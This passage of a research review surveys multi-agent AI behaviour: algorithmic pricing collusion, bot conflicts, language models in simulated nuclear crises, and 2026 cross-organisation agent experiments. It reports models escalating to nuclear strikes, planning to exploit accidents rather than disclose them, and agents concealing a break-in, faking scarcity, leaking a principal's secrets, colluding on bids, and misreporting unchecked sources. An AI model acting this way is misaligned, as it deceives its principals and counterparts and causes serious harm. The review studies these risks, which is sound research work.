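These breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that they worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market. The exchanges that run the breakers wrote this report with advice from trading firms, so they were largely assessing their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after reopening, but that buyers returned to the hardest-hit shares and the halts helped on balance. Neither study provides much evidence about runaway programs, since investors in March 2020 had a real reason to sell.

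### High prices without an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a failure that is much harder to see than runaway prices. Two sellers' programs set prices by trial and error. Each kept a running estimate of how well every price paid off, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round, and experimented less over time. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. In the standard set-up, they still captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with normal competition. The figure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

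The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut too, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to roughly where they had been. This response helps rule out the possibility that prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, since such programs would not be expected to punish a price cut. The main objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and no real shop could afford to train a program for that long.

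The best evidence from a real market comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and only after about a year. This is what one would expect if the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other, though nobody has examined the programs to check. Nothing stopped the rise in margins, and the owners had no reason to complain because they benefited from it.

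### Wikipedia bots that seemed to fight

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied the programs, called bots, that volunteers run to maintain Wikipedia. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human reverted other humans three times. But bots also made far more edits than humans, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years, with about a month between reverts.

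Most of these disputes involved bots that maintained links between language editions, perhaps because the editions had slightly different naming rules. If so, this was miscoordination. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe it ended in 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links to a shared database called Wikidata and the bots no longer had separate lists to maintain.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, dispute that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflicts. Their opening example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in March 2013 while deleting links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator had described the job in advance and obtained approval from Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, yet a simple count of reverts would make this the worst bot fight on record. Geiger and Halfaker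 examined other bot reverts in context and found that the overwhelming majority were routine and often collaborative work.

They also reject the claim that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. English Wikipedia has had a group that approves bots in some form since 2004, bot operators must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. Security software that counted deletions would have classified Addbot as an attacker.

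### A false alarm and a weapon that spread

Misreading another party is far more dangerous when that party has nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported the alert as a false alarm. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably caused the error.

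Petrov kept a false report from reaching people who would have had even less time to judge it, though he did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. He could do so because the Soviet system required a person to pass the warning on, and because he knew what a real first strike would look like, which the detector did not take into account.

Nobody had a similar chance to stop NotPetya. On 27 June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as Russian military distributed malicious code through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. The code then spread between machines by itself, using a leaked American hacking tool and passwords it collected from infected machines. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not restore the data.

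The NotPetya malware had no rule confining it to Ukraine, and it also reached Russian companies. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Firms contained the malware mainly by disconnecting machines. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and it rebuilt its network with the help of a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. The food company Mondelez spent years in a legal fight with its insurer over whether the attack counted as an act of war.

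### What carries over to language-model agents

If profnath had tested its program alone, against a rival with a fixed price, it would have found nothing wrong. The fault came from the combination of the two sellers' programs, and the same applies to two language models with different owners. But a language model would probably have avoided this particular spiral, because it can roughly estimate what a textbook costs and could have checked with its owner or the other seller.

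This flexibility also makes failures harder to predict. Eisen worked out both booksellers' multipliers to several digits by watching a web page. A language model has no fixed multiplier, and its reply may depend on the wording of a message or on what happened an hour earlier, so an owner can't work out beforehand whether a dispute will grow or fade.

Explanations could help, since Geiger and Halfaker sorted large numbers of reverts using the short summaries attached to edits, and language-model agents can explain their actions in much more detail. But a model writes each explanation anew, and the explanation may be mistaken or written to win an argument.

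A pause imposed from outside works whatever the programs are doing, so it should carry over best to AI agents, but someone must have the power to impose it. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, while agents of rival governments share no such operator. Markets also have a price index that can trigger a halt. Cyber disputes have no comparable measure of severity, although agents could stop after a set number of replies. Pausing the defence of a network under attack for 15 minutes would also do far more harm than pausing share trading for the same time.

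The pricing results are the least certain to apply to language models. Calvano's programs began with no knowledge of markets and needed an enormous number of rounds, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of writing about cartels and price wars. It might reach high prices much sooner, or refuse to try. An agent's ability to improvise could make a weapon like NotPetya less harmful, if the agent checked whether a computer belonged to the intended target before damaging it, or more harmful, if it found another way in after the defenders had closed the first.

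A language model also has the sort of background knowledge that Petrov used. Researchers can at least use a simulated crisis to test whether it would doubt the alarm, as he did.

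## Language models playing opposing states in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, a language model receives a description of a state, its rival and their dispute, and chooses what the state does next. These simulations are the most direct evidence so far of how agents of rival governments might treat each other. Some include false alarms and accidents.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of the same model in charge of eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated in some way, often in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear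 strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, so the worst results are weak evidence about models on sale.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and gave versions of GPT the same decisions. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were sometimes more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

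Those models are now several generations old. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to newer models and more realistic conflicts, to study legal and moral risks as well as escalation.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347, while Beta has a much larger army and a leader described as unpredictable.

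Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models chose from 30 options, seeing a description of each but not the score Payne had given it. Surrender scored −95, the first nuclear warning 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, and an all-out attack on the rival's capital and cities 1,000. Whoever chose the more forceful option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a large enough lead ended the game.

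Payne also added accidents. Any action at 125 or above on the ladder had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its rival saw only the more severe action.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The models' records against each other changed sharply:

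| Wins against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake. Once it escalated to the nuclear level, its actions went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned that they could push it. In games with a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances. In one contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

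Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that approaching defeat could overcome, but says nobody outside the company can prove this.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, including a threatened coup and an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) separated them in a much simpler game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two models chose each period to attack (defect) or do nothing. War broke out in 65 per cent of games when the models didn't know how long the game would last, and in every game when they knew it would last exactly ten periods.

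This supports the idea that a known end point is dangerous, though probably for a different reason in each game. In Chupilkin's game, each side has reason to attack in the last period, so each has reason to attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. In Payne's game, a losing side runs out of turns to recover. Common Dreams reported that Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, told New Scientist that very short timelines could give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. If so, governments might rely on such models most when a deadline makes the models most aggressive.

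### How many games involved nuclear use

Reports of the tournament disagree on whether 95 per cent of its games involved nuclear use or nuclear signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, and HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that at least one was fired in 20 of 21 matches. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions only signalling, but the same page quotes Payne on tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games.

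In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides at least threatened or signalled nuclear action. At least one side reached 450, the level of tactical nuclear use, in 20 of the 21 games as well. The exception was apparently the same game in both counts, a 40-turn match in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went above 125.

The figures for individual models are lower because sometimes only one side in a game reached 450. Claude reached it in 12 of its 14 appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. A game in which a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

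Even so, not every option at 450 or above counts as nuclear "use", because those at 850 and 950 are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games in which nobody later fired one, the number of games with an actual strike would fall from 20 to 17, or 81 per cent of all games. The totals also include actions that an accident made more severe, so although nuclear weapons were fired in most games, a model had not always chosen to fire them.

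All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident after choosing a slightly less extreme action.

### Threats and concessions

Nuclear threats seldom made a rival back down. The rival de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at 125 or above. Most of those actions were warnings or threats, although Axios describes the figure as the response to nuclear use. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 turns) in an appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" preceded de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases.

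Payne doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated after ordinary military moves, so it's unclear whether the threats made matters worse or had little effect.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their decisions. For a side that had advanced, this would ordinarily count as a withdrawal, so the claim that models never withdrew is slightly too strong.

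The rules also discouraged concessions. A model that made one would normally lose ground to a rival that acted more forcefully, and it couldn't trade its concession for one from the other side. The bargaining range described earlier had almost no role in this game, because the models couldn't sign a settlement dividing the territory.

Two copies of the same model did not reliably reach peace either. Claude's game against itself escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40 turns. The two games used different scenarios, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

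### False alarms and accidents

One of Payne's scenarios resembles Petrov's situation. Each side reads that its rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. Claude, playing against Gemini, identified significant gaps in its intelligence reports. It reasoned that acting on a mistaken report could itself start a nuclear war, and it began by returning its forces to their original positions.

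Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. It had more evidence than the first alarm, since GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while stepping up its actual nuclear attacks. Unlike Petrov, Gemini had also been told, in the scenario text, that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

The accidents tested whether a side can tell a mistake from an attack. The clearest example comes from turn 19 of a 20-turn game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, in which GPT-5.2 was losing and faced the overthrow of its government.

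On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it threatened a nuclear strike but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini noticed the mismatch, concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and predicted an all-out conventional attack next. Gemini could not see GPT-5.2's signal for turn 19 before making its own move.

GPT-5.2 then chose several small nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed territory, and wrote that the strikes would avoid population centres. An accident escalated them by three steps, to an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. GPT-5.2 was told that the escalation was unintended, but Gemini could see only the attack. The game ended there, so Gemini never had to decide how to respond. Some of Payne's footnotes list the all-out attack as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear this was an accident.

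In a different game, the rival did have time to respond. GPT-5.2 mistook a random accident by Claude for a character trait, describing Claude as an opponent with a consistent tendency to escalate and unreliable signals.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. Although prompted to consider telling the other side that an action was accidental, no model did. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it unpredictable. Disclosure might not have helped much, since a state that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident.

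### Single questions about nuclear policy

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models separate questions instead of running a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping others from building them. They then turned these into 9,514 prompts by placing different countries in the scenarios and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

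In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that were nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers and none of Claude's.

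The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

The country being advised mattered more than added urgency. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of longer answers, models advising China often cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

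The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear share significantly for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM.

A model's caution in a crisis didn't carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Almost every model advised almost every country against building nuclear weapons.

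### Wording and language

Models are also inconsistent when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from multiple-choice options. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) gave models military crisis scenarios in this free-form format and found that rewording the prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed their decisions.

The language a model reasons in can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a scripted game. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory without retaliation. In a version where the country is certain to win even without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English, but never when it was in Japanese.

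To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but could not inspect the training data. The rise from 40 per cent with no language instruction to 93 per cent is at least as striking, because the only change was telling the model to reason in the language of the prompt.

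All three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese in at least one version of the game. The other five models launched in most runs in every language. The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark used only English scenarios, so its results might differ in other languages too.

### Why games and questions give different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent nuclear studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests:

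| Study | The decision | What a nuclear strike achieves | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | One move per turn against a rival that responds | Usually gains territory | Reached tactical use or above in 9 of 14 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no further moves | No fixed reward | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | The last move of a scripted game | Certain victory, no retaliation | Launched in every run in English |

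An obvious difference between Touchent's simulation and the benchmark is the reward for a strike. Touchent tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, and the prompt never mentions civilians. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in at least half of its English runs in Touchent's simulation, but chose nuclear use in only 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers in the benchmark.

The studies also count differently. A game in Payne's tournament counts as nuclear if either side crosses the threshold even once. The average game had almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. If each had an independent 8 per cent chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, which is ERNIE's rate in the benchmark, 92 per cent of games would include at least one.

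The gap between 95 and 2 per cent is much smaller when measured per decision. In Payne's appendix, 28 actions at 450 or above were followed by another turn, about 4 per cent of all decisions. Even if both sides had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, the share would be under 11 per cent. Both shares are still above the benchmark's 2 per cent.

Each decision in a game depends on earlier ones, because each side responds to the other. One unusual answer can provoke the rival, whose reaction then becomes part of the situation for every later turn. In the benchmark, an unusual answer doesn't affect any other answer. A government asking a model for a single opinion is closer to the benchmark, while two governments whose agents respond to each other are closer to the tournament.

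### More than two sides, and firms

Chupilkin also ran the attack-or-wait game with three models instead of two, and the share of games ending in war rose from 65 to 81 per cent. Much of this increase may have come simply from having another player that could attack. If each player had the same independent chance of attacking, and two players went to war 65 per cent of the time, three would do so 79 per cent of the time. The models differed a lot in aggression, which lowers that estimate, so fear of a second rival probably also had some effect. Most of the two-player wars began with a pre-emptive attack in the first period, before either side had done anything to provoke the other, rather than through gradual escalation.

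In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. Eight models, including DeepSeek V3.2, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its original level.

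Simulations with companies as players are much rarer. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices that students received in four training exercises. One exercise, about a wildfire in the United States, included public agencies, the Red Cross, a power company and Amazon, with Google and Microsoft as a joint player. The models agreed with the students more often in this exercise than in any of the other three, which were geopolitical. But the players in a disaster response mostly want the same thing, and the exercise lasted only one round, so it offers no evidence about how agents of rival firms would handle a dispute.

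In the geopolitical exercises, both the models and the students made more severe choices in the second round. Agreement between each model and the students fell from 25–54 per cent in the first round to 16–33 per cent in the second. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

### Objections and replies

Payne's rules reward escalation, and some of his scenarios explicitly encourage it. One states that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and another that all options must be considered. Payne replies that the prompts alone can't explain what the models did, because models given the same rules and background behaved very differently. This is a convincing argument about the differences between models, but it doesn't show how often models would use nuclear weapons under rules that let them reach a settlement,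 which may be the more important question for governments.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The benchmark's results make this problem more serious, because a model that often changes its answer to a single question could play a whole game differently the next time. GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines is large enough to be worth testing, but the evidence is four games without a deadline and eight with one. Chupilkin's results are more reliable because each model played 20 games under each set of rules, though the game is far simpler.

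Most of these simulations use invented countries, so their results may not carry over to any particular pair of states. In the benchmark, the nuclear share tripled between the United States and North Korea, which suggests that the choice of countries matters.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They're right that such games can't replace games with human players in research on war. But we need data about language models to predict what AI agents will do.

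They also suggest that the models' training data explains the escalation. Published work on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Jervis's, deals mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Private discussions of doubt and restraint rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

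None of the three nuclear studies had people make the same decisions, so they can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Payne compares his results with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but real leaders faced real deaths. People playing a game with the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons, and the models may likewise have treated the crisis as a game. Touchent found that several of the nine models tested refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game.

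Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament, as he expected, and he says some follow-up work is under way. Even a repeat with the latest models would test them in a bare form that governments would not use. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version, and recommend testing each complete system separately.

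## Experiments on messages and negotiation between agents of different organisations

Agents that act for companies have been tested more realistically than those that act for governments. In several 2026 experiments, researchers gave complete agents their own files, tools and confidential instructions, and let them deal with agents working for someone else. The tasks were ordinary, such as agreeing a contract, investigating a break-in or ordering a group meal.

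### Private files and separate principals

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the business-software company Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs of such tasks in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*. Each agent ran in a sealed computing environment with its own documents and passwords, and a brief from its principal. The only authorised route to another agent was a message service. Agents could use it to look up other agents in a directory, send messages and wait for replies, and the agent leading the task could use it to file the final result. No agent was supposed to be able to finish a task alone.

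The 488 scenarios ranged from cooperative to competitive. In a typical cooperative scenario, agents on a legal team held different documents needed for a single memo. In the middle were scenarios where agents worked on the same task but had conflicting reasons to share or hide information. The competitive scenarios included car sales, auctions and contract negotiations. Only 58 scenarios were competitive and 374 were cooperative, so the study offers much less evidence about rivals than its size suggests.

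The researchers scored each run on three measures: what the computer logs recorded, whether the final result was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages. A run could score well on one and badly on another. In one dispute over poor service, a vendor's agent and a client's agent settled on $24,000 in credits. Both filed the same figure, and the result passed all ten checks. But to justify refusing part of the claim, the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about what caused one of the failures, and its owner wouldn't know unless someone read the messages.

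### Four kinds of failure

Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 types of failure and sorted them into four groups.

**Discovery and delegation** covers agents that never find or use the help available. An agent reviewing a fee letter needed a commitment letter that another agent held. The directory listed three other agents, but the reviewing agent contacted none of them and wrote that the document was unavailable. Whether agents contacted others depended mostly on how the task was worded. They usually asked for a document if their instructions named the agent holding it, but often asked nobody if they had to use the directory to work out who held it.

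**Grounding and consistency** covers agents that are wrong about what the other side holds, or that file records that don't match. In an antitrust case, a lead agent waited four times for replies and then filed its memo. The specialist with the key expert report finished its assessment too late to deliver it. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1. Larger teams more often filed too early, because the lead had more replies to wait for.

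**Verification** covers agents that don't check a claim, or notice that it is wrong and do nothing about it. In one case, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents, but the merchant's agent offered two and said the rest depended on a factory delivery. The shopper's agent pointed out that this contradicted the warehouse's public shipping board, and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent refused, although the warehouse held 40 tents. The shopper's agent gave up and bought nothing, so the false scarcity also lost the merchant a sale.

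**Conduct and fidelity** covers agents that act against their own principal or break the rules of the setting. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent was told to keep its minimum price of $350,000 secret, but included the figure in a message confirming that it had filed the agreement. The leak came too late to change this deal, but the buyer could use the figure in any later negotiation with the seller.

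Collusion also belongs to this last group. When instructions encouraged car buyers' agents to work together against the seller, some models did so in almost every market. Others consistently refused, and one Claude agent told the proposer that the scheme was bid rigging. No model colluded without such encouragement. Calvano's pricing programs did collude without encouragement, but they had far longer to learn.

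The study can't show whether the model or the surrounding software caused these differences, because each model family ran in its own harness. It reports which failures occurred but doesn't estimate how common they would be in business.

### One break-in, two records

In the investigation of a simulated break-in, two agents ended up with contradictory records after a civil exchange. One agent, the incident commander, had private instructions to cover up what had happened. The other handled the forensic evidence. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

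An agent normally calls up the directory, which lists the other agents and what they can do, before sending a message. Here the commander told the forensics agent that an automated job had run at about 03:14 from an internal machine, through an account for releasing payments software. It refused to share more of its log. The two sides' logs gave different source addresses, so the commander asked the forensics agent not to rule out a logging fault. It added that an outside supplier's records might settle the matter, but not during that shift.

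The forensics agent replied that the claim conflicted with the address in its own evidence. It left that evidence unchanged, but agreed that it couldn't rule out a logging fault without seeing the commander's log entry.

Both agents then filed their records. The commander reported a performance problem in a content-delivery network, the servers that pass on copies of web pages. The forensics agent reported that someone outside the network had misused an access token, but left the field for the compromised service blank. The system accepted both records, apparently because it checked each one separately.

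The commander had shared a fact, withheld the log entry that would have settled the question, and suggested an innocent explanation for the gap. A rule that kept the incident open until both records named the same cause would have exposed the disagreement, but it would not have shown which side was right. Some agents checked for disagreements without such a rule. In a negotiation over cloud services, the buyer's agent listed every term before filing and asked the seller's agent to correct any difference, and their records matched.

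### Nobody goes back to the source

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't refetch a document or rerun a database query.

One group of tasks involved questions about recent events, such as who won the 2026 World Cup. In one run, a lead agent received quotations from other agents and filed the answer with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The answer was correct, but the lead agent had not opened any of the sources. In another run, the team scored zero after the only agent with web access reported that it had none. That agent's built-in browsing tool had failed twice, and it never tried its other route to the web.

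Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless checks are built into the protocol or the rules of the task. Such checks worked in several scenarios. When one agent submitted a trained model for release, an automatic comparison rejected it because its outputs differed from the expected ones. Later versions matched the expected outputs and passed. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders had nothing to gain from deception because the rules awarded the win to the highest authorised bid.

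The conclusion is a little too strong. The runs were mostly tagged automatically, so the researchers may have missed an occasional check. In many scenarios the source was also in another agent's sealed environment, where no other agent could have checked it. The World Cup example is better evidence, because the lead agent could have opened the sources itself.

Agents did compare claims with documents they already had, but this often changed nothing. In another simulated break-in, an analyst agent objected that the lead had isolated the wrong machine, but the lead refused to change its decision. The analyst described the right machine in its written account but entered the wrong one in the field that counted.

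### Honest mistakes that look like lies

The agent that wrongly reported having no web access had given up too early, while the merchant's agent was hiding 40 tents. Both told another agent that something was unavailable, and a reader can't tell from the messages alone which one was a mistake and which was concealment.

Written reports have the same problem. One legal memo listed an expert report and a sales file as "not provided", although two agents in the directory held them and nobody had asked for them. A client who later discovered the documents might reasonably suspect a cover-up. In a customer-service task, the lead blamed a marketing agent for failing to issue a record, but had never sent that agent a message.

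Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell mistakes from deception because they had both sides' logs and private instructions, whereas a real firm has only its own. A firm that treats every false statement as a lie will stop dealing with honest partners, but if it assumes every such statement is a mistake, others will easily cheat it. Jervis identified the same difficulty in judging hostile states.

Even with complete logs, an outsider can't judge whether an agent was wrong to withhold information without knowing what its principal wanted and what the rules of the setting required. A seller's agent is doing its job when it hides its minimum price, but an incident commander should not hide evidence of a break-in.

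### Forgetting to release the lock

Some models check claims when told of a conflict. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks in which other agents made reports that contradicted the evidence or competed for the same files. In a typical case, an agent reports that a new version of a website is working, but a picture of the monitoring screen shows that it is failing. The instructions mention the contradiction but not which side is right. Stronger models inspected the picture, while weaker ones tended to believe the report.

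Besides finding the truth, the model usually had to repair the fault and close the job properly, for example by handing it to another agent or releasing a lock (a marker that stops others from changing a file while someone is working on it). Across the models, 58 to 72 per cent of these closing steps failed. Steps that depended on timing, such as acting before a permission expired, failed 83 to 97 per cent of the time.

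The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 28.7 per cent of the tasks, although it passed about two-thirds of the individual checks. The average task had between five and six required checks, and missing any of them meant failing the task. GPT-6 Astra rarely ran out of steps, but it often stopped by itself before releasing a lock or handing over the work.

Within one company, an administrator can remove a forgotten lock, but an agent from another company may have to wait and could mistake the delay for obstruction.

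Fixing a conflict also appeared much harder than diagnosing it. The pass rate was 28.1 per cent when models only had to investigate and 11.0 per cent when they had to act on what they found. Control tasks showed no similar fall. But this comparison used only 20 scenario templates and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The other agents' messages were also written in advance, so the models couldn't ask them questions.

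### One agent each, or one for everybody

Firms and colleagues usually want their own agents, even when they share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which came out of a research fellowship run by Anthropic, measured what they lose by having separate agents. It compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four environments.

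In the budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing allowance that was too small for all their jobs. In the merge queue, four programmers needed to merge their changes into a shared code base before a deadline. In the clinic, patients needed urgent appointments, but the calendar was full. In the last environment, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

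The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Environment | Separate agents against one coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% against 64% of the best possible value | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | 81% against 92% of the best possible value | Stating the order of priority and dropping the last change (97%) |
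| Clinic | 71% against 84% of urgent cases handled properly | Firmer booking instructions (95%) |
| Group orders | Honoured the special request about half as often | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages, which rescued 73% of failed runs, against 46% for a plain rerun |

The group orders failed partly because the special request often arrived too late. Across four models, the request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of the runs that ended in an order, but it entered that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47 to 67 per cent. The agent was much more likely to honour the request if it arrived in time. Letting only a lead agent place orders made almost no difference, because the lead could order just as hastily.

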